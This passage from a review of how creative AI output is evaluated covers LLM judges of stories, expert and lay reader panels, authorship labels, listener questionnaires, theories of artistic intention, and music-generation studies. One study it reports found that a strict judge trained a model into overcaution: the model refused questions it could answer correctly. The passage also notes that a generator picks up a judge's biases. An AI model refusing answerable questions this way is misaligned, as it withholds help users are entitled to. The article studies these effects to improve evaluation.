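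Surprise is the logarithm of perplexity, so a negative b means that the judge prefers the more predictable story. For OLMo-2, b was −0.057 in the base model and −0.069 at the end of training. For a typical pair, whose surprise differed by 0.4, that change makes the judge only about half a percentage point more likely to choose the predictable story. For Zephyr, b changed in the opposite direction. The data are also consistent with a somewhat larger shift, up to about 5 percentage points for the pairs that differed most in surprise.

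Training did damage something else. Before the main test, the researchers checked whether each judge preferred a story to the same words in random order.

| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, fully trained | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, base | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, after example answers | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, fully trained | 40% | 98% |

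The figures give the share of pairs in which the judge chose the real story. When asked about creativity, most of the trained judges tended to pick whichever text came first. Zephyr's middle version chose the scrambled words 87 per cent of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it treated "creative" as "unusual", whether or not the text was any good. That would be originality without effectiveness, and the standard definition of creativity requires both. Anyone who plans to ask a judge about creativity could run this check first, since it takes little effort.

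The judges were also poor at detecting whether a story matched its prompt. When asked which of two stories was better, one written for the prompt and the other for a different prompt, they chose the matching story only 50 to 70 per cent of the time. A judge that fails to detect when a story ignores the requested subject is unlikely to detect when it misses an expressive goal. These judges were small models, with about 7 billion parameters each, and larger ones may do much better.

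The study leaves open whether judges would prefer a predictable story to an equally good but less predictable one, because the researchers could not reliably produce such pairs. When they made the Zephyr generator choose words more randomly, one story became incoherent, placing a river on a map and then treating it as missing. Across eight pairs made in different ways, the two researchers preferred the more predictable story six times. A judge that gives unpredictable stories lower marks may therefore be doing so because they are confused. This weakens one possible reading of the August study, in which Llama gave lower marks for originality to stories it found harder to predict.

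### Consistent scores for literary depth

Another approach is to give the judge more detailed criteria and make it check its work. In *SAGE*, Wang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-5-mini mark 100 short stories for their treatment of culture, emotion and philosophical questions. Over five rounds, the model cited evidence, looked for biases such as imposing Western norms, and revised its marks. A separate language-model evaluator marked the same stories without seeing the first one's results.

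In 98.8 per cent of cases, the marks changed by less than 0.3 points on a five-point scale between the last two rounds. The two evaluators agreed more than 94 per cent of the time. When Claude Sonnet marked 30 of the stories, its scores were about half a point lower than GPT-5-mini's but correlated with them at 0.78.

These results measure agreement between language models, but consistent scores aren't necessarily valid, since a judge that gave every story a 4 would be perfectly consistent. To test validity, Wang and Zhou took 15 pairs of stories with established critical reputations and found that the scores matched the critics' ranking in 13. That is much better than chance, but GPT-5-mini may have learned those reputations from its training data.

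Another result makes the scores harder to trust. When Wang and Zhou repeated the evaluation with only each story's title and author, the averages changed by at most 0.05 points. The model could have relied on prior knowledge of the classics, but the averages for AI-written stories also stayed within 0.09 points, although their titles gave no indication of literary quality. Wang and Zhou conclude that the scores do not depend on reputation. The judge may instead need very little information to give each kind of story a typical score, in which case reading the text contributed less than the detailed procedure suggests. Scores for individual stories may also have changed more than the averages did.

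The stories by canonical authors such as Chekhov and Borges averaged 4.02, commercial genre fiction 3.85 and AI stories 2.83. The AI stories were 0.79 points behind the canonical ones on emotion but about 1.4 behind on culture and philosophy. Wang and Zhou argue that a model can learn emotional patterns from its corpus, while cultural criticism requires a writer to take a stance. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the scores did not reliably separate the canonical stories from genre fiction, so they provide limited support for claims about literary depth.

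The judge in SAGE placed AI stories far below human ones, while the judge in the August study placed them slightly above. SAGE compared classics and published genre fiction with stories by Mistral, Gemma and Llama models, while the August study compared amateur fiction with stories by five leading models. Because the comparisons were so different, neither result establishes a general bias that a developer could correct with a fixed adjustment to the judge's scores.

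### When the judge becomes the reward

A judge that is only moderately accurate may still be useful in training. Some developers first train the judge for this role. Li and colleagues mention LitBench and StoryER, whose trained models score a story or choose between two without giving reasons. The system Li and colleagues built at Alibaba writes out its reasons before choosing.

They began with more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations that professional screenwriters had compared, and trained the judge in steps:

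1. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each pair twice, with the order swapped, and explained its choice.
2. The researchers kept about 1,400 pairs for which both verdicts matched the screenwriter's, and trained a smaller model to reproduce the explanations and verdicts.
3. Reinforcement learning then rewarded that model for correct verdicts on the remaining pairs, and on additional pairs for which several language models had all agreed.

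On 500 new pairs, the trained judge agreed with screenwriters more often than larger general-purpose models did.

| Judge | Agreement with screenwriters |
|---|---|
| Trained judge that explains its choice | 68.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% |
| Trained model that gives only a score | 54.1% |

The researchers then used their judge to train a story generator. For each request, the generator produced several continuations, and the program picked one at random as a reference. Each of the others received a reward of +1 if the judge ranked it above the reference and −1 if not.

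A judge that is right 68.3 per cent of the time gives the better of two stories an average reward of 0.683 − 0.317, or about 0.37. At 54.1 per cent, the average is only 0.08. Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, so the generator still improves, but if the judge consistently favours long or ornate stories, the generator learns to write those.

In this case, people preferred the trained generator's stories to those of its earlier version in 72.4 per cent of 300 comparisons and preferred the earlier version's in 17.5 per cent, with the rest tied. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the generator won 59.1 per cent and lost 25.4 per cent. It also won 62.7 per cent of comparisons with a version trained the same way but rewarded by the model that gives only a score. Using a better judge therefore improved the generator's stories, at least for moderate amounts of training.

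Because people saw two stories at a time, these comparisons would not show whether the generator's stories had become more alike. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the judge also reflects the taste of particular annotators. But the task gave the generator character profiles, the earlier plot and an outline, so the judge could take at least some of the maker's intentions into account.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), a study of factual questions, suggests how a judge's dislikes might spread. Small models were trained to answer questions or say "I don't know", and an LLM judge often provided the reward. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. After training with this judge, Llama-3.1-8B refused to answer 98 per cent of the new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly, including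 one about the Roman Empire. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model still got 94 per cent of the refused capitals right.

The twelve verdicts were enough to cause this. With a more lenient grader, changing only those verdicts from acceptance to rejection raised the refusal rate for such capitals from 5 to 90 per cent. The loss did not show in the model's overall accuracy or refusal rate. Preferences about form also spread. Rewarding long answers produced longer answers to new questions in all eight runs that tested it.

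Nobody has run the same experiment on fiction, where a model has no single correct answer to withhold. But a generator trained with a judge that marked down a few unresolved endings might learn to avoid them altogether, even when a user asks for one. The generator could still win most comparisons with its earlier version, because few requests need such an ending. A developer could check for this by asking both versions for the kinds of story the judge tends to mark down.

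In Yue and Vance's experiments, a majority vote of five judges caused the same loss because the judges were uncertain about the same things. Judges may differ more about fiction. *Subjective Evaluation Profile Analysis of Science Fiction* (2025) found that language models had distinguishable scoring patterns on ten short stories. A panel of different models could therefore cancel out some individual preferences, but not a negative bias that all its members share.

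## Whose judgement should decide: general audiences, experts or makers?

Researchers tested LLM judges against volunteer readers, screenwriters and literary critics, each time treating the human judgements as the standard. But human judgements are also measurements, and they can be unreliable or biased. A listener may answer differently on another day, and everyone in a listening test may share a prejudice about computer-made music. People can also accurately answer a question that has little to do with what the maker wanted.

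### Agreement among experts

In 1982, the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed a way to measure creativity without first deciding what makes a work creative. Under her consensual assessment technique, a product is creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. In April 2026, *Random Forest Predicts Human Ratings of Creative Stories* still called this technique the "gold standard" for rating creative work.

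Amabile developed the technique for experiments on how people's surroundings affect what they make. The creativity tests of the time were designed to find differences between individuals, which made them unsuitable for comparing groups. Amabile and Pillemer (2012), in *Perspectives on the Social Psychology of Creativity*, describe the procedure:

1. Give everyone an open-ended task that leaves room for new ideas, does not depend much on special skills, and ends in something a judge can assess.
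2. Recruit outside judges with experience in the field.
3. Have each judge rate the works alone, using their own idea of creativity and comparing the works with one another.
4. Check that the judges agree. A reliability of 0.70 or more is usually considered acceptable.

Amabile's guidelines also call for a random order and separate ratings of qualities such as technique and aesthetic appeal, according to *A Decision Tree Based Methodology for Evaluating Creativity in Engineering Design*.

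Researchers often calculate reliability for the panel's average rating, which becomes more reliable as they add judges. If the ratings of any two judges have a correlation of r, the average of k judges has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If judges' ratings correlate at 0.2, the reliability of their average is 0.43 with three judges and 0.71 with ten. A large panel can pass the test even though its members agree only weakly. Its average may rank the works consistently, but a single member's opinion would be a poor guide to that ranking.

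*Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique* (Jeffries, 2012) reports that Amabile's early studies used 125 judges and work by 423 students. The judges agreed well without being given criteria. Later researchers got satisfactory results with smaller panels, but found that the judges still needed to be experts.

The technique suits comparisons of generative models, because a developer can give several models the same brief and shuffle the outputs. But the ratings are only relative, so the top-rated model may still write poor music. *Anodal tDCS to Right Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Facilitates Performance*, a brain-stimulation study of jazz musicians, notes that the experts compare improvisations with each other and not with an absolute standard such as a Miles Davis solo.

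Jeffries considers validity a harder problem than reliability. Experts with similar training may agree because they share a taste, and a work that breaks with their tradition may divide them. If half the panel gives such a work 7 out of 7 and the other half gives it 1, it averages 4, the same as a work everybody finds ordinary. Amabile's definition does not allow for the possibility that the enthusiastic half is right.

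A high creativity rating also doesn't mean that a work achieves its expressive goal. In *Music learning motivation and students' musical creative performance*, a September 2026 study of music students, three experts gave separate scores for originality, coherence, overall creative value and expressiveness, defined as the clarity and effectiveness of the emotional or artistic intention. On such a scale, a conventional piece of horror music could score high for expressiveness and low for originality. The experts practised on 20 pilot pieces before rating the rest independently. Such practice can improve agreement, but it may also lead judges to adopt a common standard they would not have used on their own.

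### Two kinds of reader

Studies disagree about whether AI fiction is better than human fiction. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that much of this disagreement comes from differences between readers. They combined five public datasets covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. The table shows how often readers in four of the datasets favoured the AI writing.

| Readers | Human writers | AI writer | AI favoured |
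|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Average writers | BART-large, a small model | 57.6% |
| 10 literature students | Writing students | 12 language models | 23.0% |
| 6 literary experts | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| 7 critics and writers | New Yorker authors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

Model strength cannot explain this order, because the weakest model did best. That model competed against less accomplished humans than GPT-4 did, but it also had different readers.

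To find out what the readers valued, Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of each story, including sentence length, readability, range of topics and changes of mood. For each reader, they trained a small model that used the differences in these features between two stories to predict which one the reader had rated higher. They then recorded how much each feature contributed to the predictions and grouped readers with similar results.

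The readers fell into two groups. Surface-focused readers, who were mostly not experts, gave more weight to vocabulary, sentence structure and readability. They tended to like elaborate sentences as long as the text stayed easy to read. Holistic readers, who were mostly experts, gave more weight to themes, rhythm, rhetorical variety and mood. The stories they preferred were less cheerful, changed mood more and moved less predictably from one sentence to the next.

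An invented example shows how this could make studies contradict each other. Story A scores 0.9 for its prose and 0.3 for its themes, and story B scores the reverse. A reader who gives prose a weight of 0.7 and themes a weight of 0.3 values A at 0.72 and B at 0.48. A reader with the opposite weights values B at 0.72 and A at 0.48. If one study recruits only the first kind of reader and another only the second, A will win in the first study and B in the second, without an error in either.

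These two kinds of reader may partly reflect differences between the stories, because none of the datasets had both lay readers and experts. In the New Yorker dataset, for example, the human stories changed mood more than most of the AI ones. A model of any reader who preferred the human stories could therefore give weight to changes of mood, even if the reader had chosen the stories for their plots. The literature students are better evidence, since they rated stories from a single collection and still fell into both groups, but there were only ten of them. In the author-emulation experiments, experts and lay readers judged the same pairs of passages and still disagreed about the quality of prompted AI writing.

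A developer can report each group's results separately. If 68 business students and six critics rated the same stories, a simple average would almost entirely reflect the students' ratings. Whether that is a problem depends on who the stories are for.

### What readers believe about the author

Readers' judgements may also depend on what they have been told about a work. *The human-authorship halo* measured this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. The researchers, Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin, took 30 of these versions in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. Then 556 people each compared five pairs and chose the passage that better matched the intended style. Some saw no author labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw the labels swapped. Thirteen language models did the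 same task. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's passage.

| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

The bias is the difference between the last two columns, which is 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for the models. Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two percentages, is 0.28 for people and 0.70 for the models, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. The correct label made people choose GPT-4's passage 7.5 points less often, and the false label made them choose it 6.2 points more often.

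Some of the effect on people may come from Queneau's fame, because the human label named Queneau and the AI label named GPT-4. The researchers found a similar bias when they repeated the test with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but this time they tested only language models.

One of the exercises was a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, in this case "e". GPT-4 used the letter nine times. The language models chose its faulty version 29 per cent of the time when the labels were correct and 64 per cent when they were swapped. People chose it less often when the labels were swapped, with the share falling from 39 to 18 per cent. Each of these human figures comes from just over 30 people, so the fall may be due to chance. Still, it suggests that labels sway people less easily when there is a rule they can check, as there isn't when they judge whether a piece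 of music is frightening.

A label may have much less effect when people read a single story. In *Know Your Author* (2026), American readers saw one of two short, uplifting AI-written stories with an AI label, a human label or no label. On average, the label had almost no effect. The AI label made readers with negative attitudes to AI less willing to recommend the story, but it reduced willingness little or not at all among readers with more positive attitudes. It also made people think the story had taken much less time to write, and those who thought it had taken longer tended to enjoy it more.

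About 14 per cent of the readers could not recall the label, although they saw it just before the story. In the Queneau experiment, both labels appeared next to the passages during every choice, which made them harder to ignore. This may explain why the results differ, but the texts and questions also differed.

Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025), in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, studied who readers think wrote a poem when they aren't told. They cut 16 Czech poems at a natural break and had GPT-4.5 write the next stanza. Each of 126 native speakers read a mix of 16 original and generated stanzas, guessed whether a poet or the model had written each one, and then rated it. Only 45.8 per cent of the guesses were correct. Frequent poetry readers did no better, although the sample included few experts.

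Readers liked the AI stanzas more than the human ones, rating them 2.0 on average against 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. But they gave an average of 2.3 to stanzas they believed were human and 1.0 to those they believed were AI. The experiment did not assign authorship labels, so this second gap has two possible explanations. Prejudice against AI may have reduced readers' enjoyment, or readers who expected AI to write bad poetry may have attributed the stanzas they disliked to AI. Marklová and colleagues say that both may be at work. The human stanzas may also have suffered more from being shown alone, since each was written as part of a longer poem.

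Hiding the author's identity makes sense when comparing models, but a publisher who wants to know how readers will receive an openly AI-written book should tell test readers that AI wrote it. Caring about authorship can also be reasonable. Someone who reads a poem about grief as a record of a person's experience has a reason to value it less after learning that nobody had that experience.

### What listeners are asked

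The results of listening tests also depend on the questions asked, which researchers often fail to report precisely. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Music Generation Models with Generative Psychometrics*, a November 2026 study, examined papers from a leading conference on music technology between 2020 and 2025. Of 648 papers, 150 were about generating music, and only five of these gave a working link to the original questionnaire.

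The researchers extracted 284 questions from the papers' descriptions. Many descriptions gave only a single word, such as "creativity", so a language model turned them into full questions and the researchers corrected the results by hand. They then converted the questions to embeddings, removed near-duplicates, and sorted the remaining 57 into six groups, which a music professor on the team named.

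| Dimension | What its most representative question is about |
|---|---|
| Rhythm | Whether the drummer keeps a steady tempo |
| Melody | The overall quality of the melody |
| Audio | The quality of the sound |
| Composition | Whether the listener likes the composition |
| Structure | Long-term structure |
| Lyrics | Whether the lyrics give a similar impression to the input text |

None of the six groups is about emotion, and this gap matters because automatic scores don't measure it either. Harmony also has no group of its own.

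However, the groups show only which questions have similar wording, because no listener answered the questions for this study. "I like this composition" and "this composition is repetitive" are in the same group, perhaps because both are about "this composition", but they require very different judgements. A listener who dislikes a clip's sound may also mark down its melody, so questions from different groups could get nearly the same answers. Researchers would need to analyse listeners' ratings to find out which qualities listeners distinguish.

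Lerch and colleagues describe similar confusion in another review, which reduced the criteria used in 40 studies to eight. One of these, melodiousness, was whether the relationships between notes were "natural and harmonious", while another, naturalness, was how realistic the sequence was. They add that an inexperienced listener, when asked only about "quality", may rate the recording instead of the music.

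Many studies ask listeners whether a person or a computer made the music. This question rewards imitation, and a model trained on students' exercises could pass because both sets of pieces sound amateurish. A model can also pass more easily when the test is small. If listeners are right 14 times out of 20, the result is not statistically significant, so a careless researcher might report that the listeners could not tell the difference, even though 70 per cent correct suggests that they may well have been able to.

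Asking listeners which clip they prefer can also mislead a composer who needs frightening music. Suppose 100 people hear a gentle clip and a harsh one. Seventy prefer the gentle clip, but 85 say the harsh one conveys more dread. These answers are compatible because the first reflects the listeners' taste and the second reflects how well each clip suits the composer's purpose. Somebody who hates horror films can still recognise that the harsh clip would suit one.

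Disagreement about which clip is better means something different from disagreement about what a clip expresses. Two people who prefer different clips can both be right about their own taste, and averaging their answers hides this, as does training a model on pooled preferences. If they disagree about whether a clip conveys dread, the clip may be ambiguous, or one of them may be unfamiliar with the conventions of horror music. Either would be useful for the composer to know.

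Asking which clip people prefer for a murder scene tells them what the music is for, but each listener still decides how much to weigh its fit with the scene against a pleasant tune or a clean recording. Asking "Did this frighten you?" is also different from asking whether the music sounds frightening, because people can recognise fear in music without feeling it. A composer who wants the audience to be afraid needs to ask whether the music frightened them, preferably while showing the scene.

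### Does the maker's intention set the standard?

Someone has to decide that conveying dread is the goal before anyone can evaluate whether a piece of music achieves it. Philosophers and critics have long disagreed about whether the maker has the authority to decide this. Much of their debate is about what a work means, but it also affects what counts as success.

The philosopher Noël Carroll takes the maker's side. According to a review of his book *On Criticism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that a work's value lies exclusively in the artist's success in achieving what they intended. He argues that audiences should appreciate the work as it is instead of looking for pleasure in their own free associations. Another argument for this side compares art to conversation, where listeners usually try to understand what the speaker means. Knowing the maker's aim also helps to separate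 faults from choices, since distortion in a recording may be either. The reviewer objects that if critics are supposed to help audiences appreciate a work's value, it is odd to limit them to the value its maker intended.

A maker's authority is harder to defend when the maker announces an intention that the work hardly supports. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation* gives the hypothetical example of Agatha Christie revealing that Hercule Poirot is a Martian in disguise. Nothing in the novels explicitly rules this out, but it would be strange to accept it as part of their meaning. Moderate defenders of intention reply that an intention counts only if it fits the rest of the work well enough. This condition excludes the Martian reading, but it also means that the maker's word alone cannot settle what the work means.

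Wimsatt and Beardsley (1946) argue in *The Intentional Fallacy* that the author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging a literary work's success. A successful poem itself shows what the poet was trying to do, but a failed one is not adequate evidence of the intention, and a critic who looks for it in letters or diaries is no longer judging the poem. They compare a poem to a pudding or a machine, which we judge by whether it works. They also argue that carrying out a plan is not enough to make something good, and give the example of a skilful murder.

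Irony is difficult for this view. In Daniel Defoe's pamphlet *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters*, the speaker attacks Protestants outside the Church of England. Many of its first readers thought Defoe meant it, and the words alone did not show them otherwise. If the pamphlet is ironic only because Defoe intended it to be, a critic who ignores his intention will misread it. Beardsley later replied that readers must have some chance of understanding the irony. If the author could not imagine anyone taking a text ironically, there is no reason to think it ironic.

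On a third view, the intended audience decides. William Tolhurst proposed in 1979 that a work means whatever its intended audience would most reasonably take the author to have meant. Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, for example, suggests that the Irish poor sell their children as food. Readers with the background knowledge Swift expected would conclude, without access to his private thoughts, that it was a satire on heartless attitudes to the poor. On Tolhurst's view, the work has that meaning even if readers without that background are simply horrified.

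If a work's meaning depended on its intended audience, an artist who wrote for three friends and relied on their private jokes could produce a work whose meaning nobody else could discover. Jerrold Levinson therefore replaces the intended audience with an ideal one that knows the public facts about the artist and the work. This makes the theory harder to use in a listening test, because a researcher can recruit people who watch horror films but can't recruit an ideal audience.

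Wimsatt and Beardsley's claim that an author's intention is unavailable has much less force when a composer writes a brief before generating any music, because the brief records what the composer wants. They also make an exception for practical messages, which succeed only if people correctly infer the intention, and music meant to warn a cinema audience of danger is partly such a message. But their claim that intention is an undesirable standard still has force, because a clip that ignores a poor brief can be better than one that satisfies it perfectly.

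For commissioned work, the maker should choose the goal and the intended audience should judge whether the work achieves it. A composer who has spent an afternoon trying to make a clip of film music frightening cannot easily tell how it sounds to someone hearing it for the first time. The audience cannot tell from the clip alone whether the composer wanted fear or pity. Experts are more useful for judging originality and technique, which inexperienced listeners may not notice, but their view of what is frightening should not override the audience's.

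This division of authority works less well when makers discover what they want as they go. Wimsatt and Beardsley note that an author who revises a poem may achieve the original intention better only in the abstract sense of having wanted to write a good poem, because the specific plan has changed. Someone who generates 200 melodies and keeps one nothing like the brief may also have changed plans while still wanting a good melody. Judging that melody by the brief would count a happy discovery as a failure. The maker's final choice is no better as a standard, because anything the maker kept would count as a success.

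## How can an evaluation start from what the work is meant to express?

If the maker chooses the goal and the intended audience judges the result, an evaluation needs people in both roles. Louie and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Expressive Communication*, the 2021 study in which a less coherent piano model was better at conveying fear. They gave people something to express, had them make music with generative models, and asked listeners which pieces expressed it better.

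### Composers, cards and listeners

The researchers took the goals from five picture cards in the board game Dixit. They chose cards whose moods differed in pleasantness and energy, and added three keywords to each card so that composers and listeners would interpret it similarly. They recruited the 26 composers through mailing lists at their own institution, and the composers' jobs included design, engineering and administration.

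One comparison was between two models, PerformanceRNN and the larger Music Transformer, which wrote more coherent phrases. The other comparison kept Music Transformer and changed the interface. With the basic interface, composers listened to random 15-second phrases, ten at a time, and picked one. With the steering interface, they chose a phrase's opening, then its continuation, then its ending, and could ask for options that were, for example, lower, slower or more dissonant. The options came from a million phrases that Music Transformer had already written, so steering made unusual phrases easier to find without expanding what the model could write.

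Composers had ten minutes with each version and wrote for the same card both times. This produced 51 pairs of pieces. Twenty online listeners compared each pair, for 1,020 comparisons in total, and said which piece better evoked the card and which sounded more musical. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −2 to 2, where 0 means no preference.

| | Music Transformer v PerformanceRNN | Steering v random phrases |
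|---|---|---|
| Listeners' average preference for evoking the card | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Composers' rating of how well the piece expressed the card | 5.32 v 4.72 | 5.38 v 4.96 |
| Composers' sense of control | 2.64 v 2.32 | 5.0 v 2.58 |

Both listener preferences are small. An average of 0.24 could mean that 56 per cent of answers strongly favoured Music Transformer and 44 per cent strongly favoured PerformanceRNN. The average also combines cards with opposite results, since Music Transformer did better on every feeling the researchers reported separately except fear. One composer found Music Transformer's output "too steady" for anything with a climax. Another used PerformanceRNN's uneven rhythms to make a creepy piece.

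Steering helped most with fear and conflict, which were uncommon in Music Transformer's random phrases. For sadness and curiosity, it did no better than picking a random phrase. One composer built fear in stages, with a slow, quiet opening, a lower and slower middle in a different key, and a faster, much lower ending for an attack by killer plants. The steered pieces for fear and conflict also sounded more musical. Composers who could choose only among random phrases had often accepted incoherent music in order to convey fear, so the incoherence was partly a result of the tool and wasn't necessary for expressing fear.

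The comparison between the models is limited by their different training corpora and by its small size. With 25 pairs and five cards, the result for fear rests on about five composers. The published significance levels seem to treat every answer as independent, although the same 20 people judged the same pieces, which makes the averages look more certain than they are.

The composers' own ratings of expression did not differ significantly in either comparison. They leaned the same way as the listeners' answers, so 26 composers may have been too few to detect a difference. Composers may also hear what they meant in the music because they already know it. Their sense of control nearly doubled with steering, but listeners noticed no benefit for some cards, so a composer's feeling of control is poor evidence that listeners will hear what the composer meant.

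### What a model can make and what a user can get

When a composer fails to get frightening music, the model may be unable to write it, or the composer may be unable to get it out of the model. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate these possibilities by splitting the user's shortfall in two:

best possible work − user's result = (best possible work − best the model can make) + (best the model can make − user's result)

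Each term is the work's value to that user. They call the first bracket the producibility gap and the second the steerability gap. If the best possible clip is worth 100 to a composer, the best clip the model could write is worth 90, and the composer gets one worth 60, then 30 of the 40 missing points come from the steerability gap. FID and similar scores can address at most the other 10.

The researchers measured steering alone by having image models make pictures and asking people to recreate each one by prompting the same model. The model had already made the picture, so any failure to recreate it came from steering. Across ten models and 554 pictures, other people rated 60 per cent of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first only 62 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no progress. A language model that reworded the first prompt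 without seeing the goal or any results produced about half as much improvement as people did. Much of the apparent progress may therefore have come from having several tries.

People did better with a different interface, in which they chose between variations of their current picture instead of rewriting prompts. A program trained with reinforcement learning suggested the variations. Their last picture was closer to the goal than their first 74 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for prompting.

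Copying a picture has one right answer, whereas many different clips could be frightening enough for a film. A copying test therefore shows whether people can control a model, but not whether the results convey anything. People can also fail because they describe their goal badly. *Brickify* (2025) checked for this without giving participants' instructions to an image model, by asking three outside raters whether the instructions described a target image well enough.

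### Testing moods one at a time

Later music studies have usually left out the composer who works with the model, which has let some test many more clips than Louie and colleagues did. In *AImoclips*, Go, Han and colleagues (2025) gave six music systems 12 emotion words, such as "scared", "gloomy" and "calm". Then 111 Korean speakers rated how pleasant and energetic the clips sounded, and the researchers compared these ratings with published ratings of the words.

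Every system's clips sounded more neutral than the words. Clips from the commercial services Suno and Udio also sounded more pleasant than requested. Listeners rated the two services' clips for "happy", "excited" and "energetic" much the same as their clips for "angry", "anxious" and "scared". Go and colleagues suggest that people may hear good sound quality as pleasantness. If so, a service that has improved by general standards may have become less suitable for horror. But the test included no human-composed music, and a ten-second clip by a skilled composer might also sound more neutral than the word "scared".

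Qi, Song and Yu (2026) included that comparison in *A study on the emotional accuracy of generative AI music*. They played 16 excerpts by human composers and 16 by Suno V3, a 2024 model, to 283 students in China. The students chose from eight emotions, and the table shows how often they chose the intended one.

| Intended emotion | Human composers | Suno V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Grief | 92.2% | 88.0% |
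| Rage | 78.4% | 53.0% |
| Terror | 63.6% | 46.6% |
| Ecstasy | 63.6% | 42.1% |

Suno scored 41 percentage points lower on terror than on grief, but human composers also scored 29 points lower. Most of Suno's drop therefore seems to come from terror being harder to recognise, and its 17-point gap to the human music is a fairer measure of its weakness. The human excerpts set a high standard, since they included Bernard Herrmann's music for *Psycho*. The results also varied between groups of listeners. In a preliminary test with 30 other students, at least 80 per cent recognised the intended emotion in each Suno piece.

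Asking listeners which piece they prefer can give a different result from asking which better produces the intended mood. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2025), in *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, gave Suno and a human producer the same briefs for a calming and an upbeat piece. The 152 listeners slightly preferred the AI music (51.2 per cent of choices, against 43.1 for the human music). But when they chose the piece that better produced the intended feeling, they favoured the human music (58.9 per cent of choices, against 33.9 for the AI music). This is good evidence that people can separate the two questions, but weak evidence that human music works better, because there were only four pieces and the company that made the human ones employed one of the researchers.

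Researchers can also replace the listeners with a program. In *How Well Do Generative Music Models Follow Emotion Conditioning?*, Heydari (2026) used an emotion-recognition network to estimate the pleasantness and energy of 1,000 recordings. Three music systems tried to reproduce each recording's mood, and the same network scored the results. This method is fast, but the network can repeat its mistakes in setting the target when it scores the results. If it confuses loudness with anger, it will accept a loud clip as an angry one. Heydari acknowledges that the scores show consistency within one network, not what people hear.

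Heydari concluded from the smaller errors for pleasantness that the systems reproduced it better than energy. Go and colleagues' listeners found the opposite, and Heydari's own correlations support the listeners' finding. For systems given text prompts, the target and the result correlated at 0.61 to 0.67 for energy but only 0.44 to 0.52 for pleasantness. The errors for pleasantness may be small because the recordings hardly differ in pleasantness.

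### Profiles for particular uses

*Beyond Static Benchmarks* (Lerch, 2026) proposes replacing single scores such as FAD with a separate profile for each genre or use, such as music for advertisements. Each profile would specify the reference recordings, the features to measure and how to calculate distances. Musicians could interpret some of the features, such as tempo and timbre, while others would be embeddings. A chart would show the results on several axes without combining them into a ranking. Profiles would have version numbers so that researchers could compare results from different papers, and a consortium would approve new versions and retire old ones.

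This would solve part of the horror composer's problem, because a horror profile could be used to compare frightening music with other frightening music. Versions would also make it easier to withdraw a score that developers had learned to exploit. Once the profile existed, scoring a model would take little time or money. Most of the expense would be in choosing the recordings, keeping them up to date and running the consortium. But the score would still measure corpus similarity, so somebody would have to check that music with a good score on the horror profile frightened listeners. Even then, the score would not show whether a piece suited a particular scene.

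*MusGU+* (2026) also avoids a single ranking, but it rates music systems on how easily musicians can adapt, use and control them rather than on the music they produce. Musicians can search for a system by the criteria they care about.

### Asking makers about the tool

The Creativity Support Index is a questionnaire that people fill in after working with a tool. It covers exploration, expressiveness, immersion, enjoyment, collaboration and whether the results were worth the effort. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) used it with comedians who wrote material with language models, and explains that scores run from 0 to 100, with 90 considered excellent and 50 mediocre. *Beyond Productivity* (2025), a review of research on creativity tools, counted 50 studies that included all or part of the index. *AI Drawing Partner* (2025) describes a newer version for working with AI, which adds communication,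 alignment, agency and partnership.

The questionnaire avoids the cost of outside judges, but somebody still has to recruit makers and give them time to work. It measures the makers' experience, which can improve without the work becoming more effective. In *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025), people designed posters on themes such as spending less time on phones. They rated an experimental tool called HAICo above ChatGPT on all five dimensions of the index the researchers used. HAICo's images were also more novel (3.22 against 2.41), but not significantly more useful. People may reasonably choose a tool because they enjoy it, but a developer would need another test to find out whether the posters worked.

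### Stating the criteria first

Anna Jordanous's Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems, or SPECS, makes evaluators say what they are looking for before they test anything:

1. Define creativity, first in general and then for the kind of work in question.
2. Turn the definition into standards that somebody can test.
3. Test the system against those standards.

*Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) lists the 14 possible components of creativity that come with SPECS, including originality, value, competence in the field, spontaneity and emotional involvement. Evaluators may leave some out or add their own. In the case studies in *Modelling Creativity* (2016), evaluators weighted the components by their importance in the field and assessed each one separately, which showed where each system was strong or weak. The results generally matched those of other evaluation methods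 and opinion surveys on which systems were the most and least creative.

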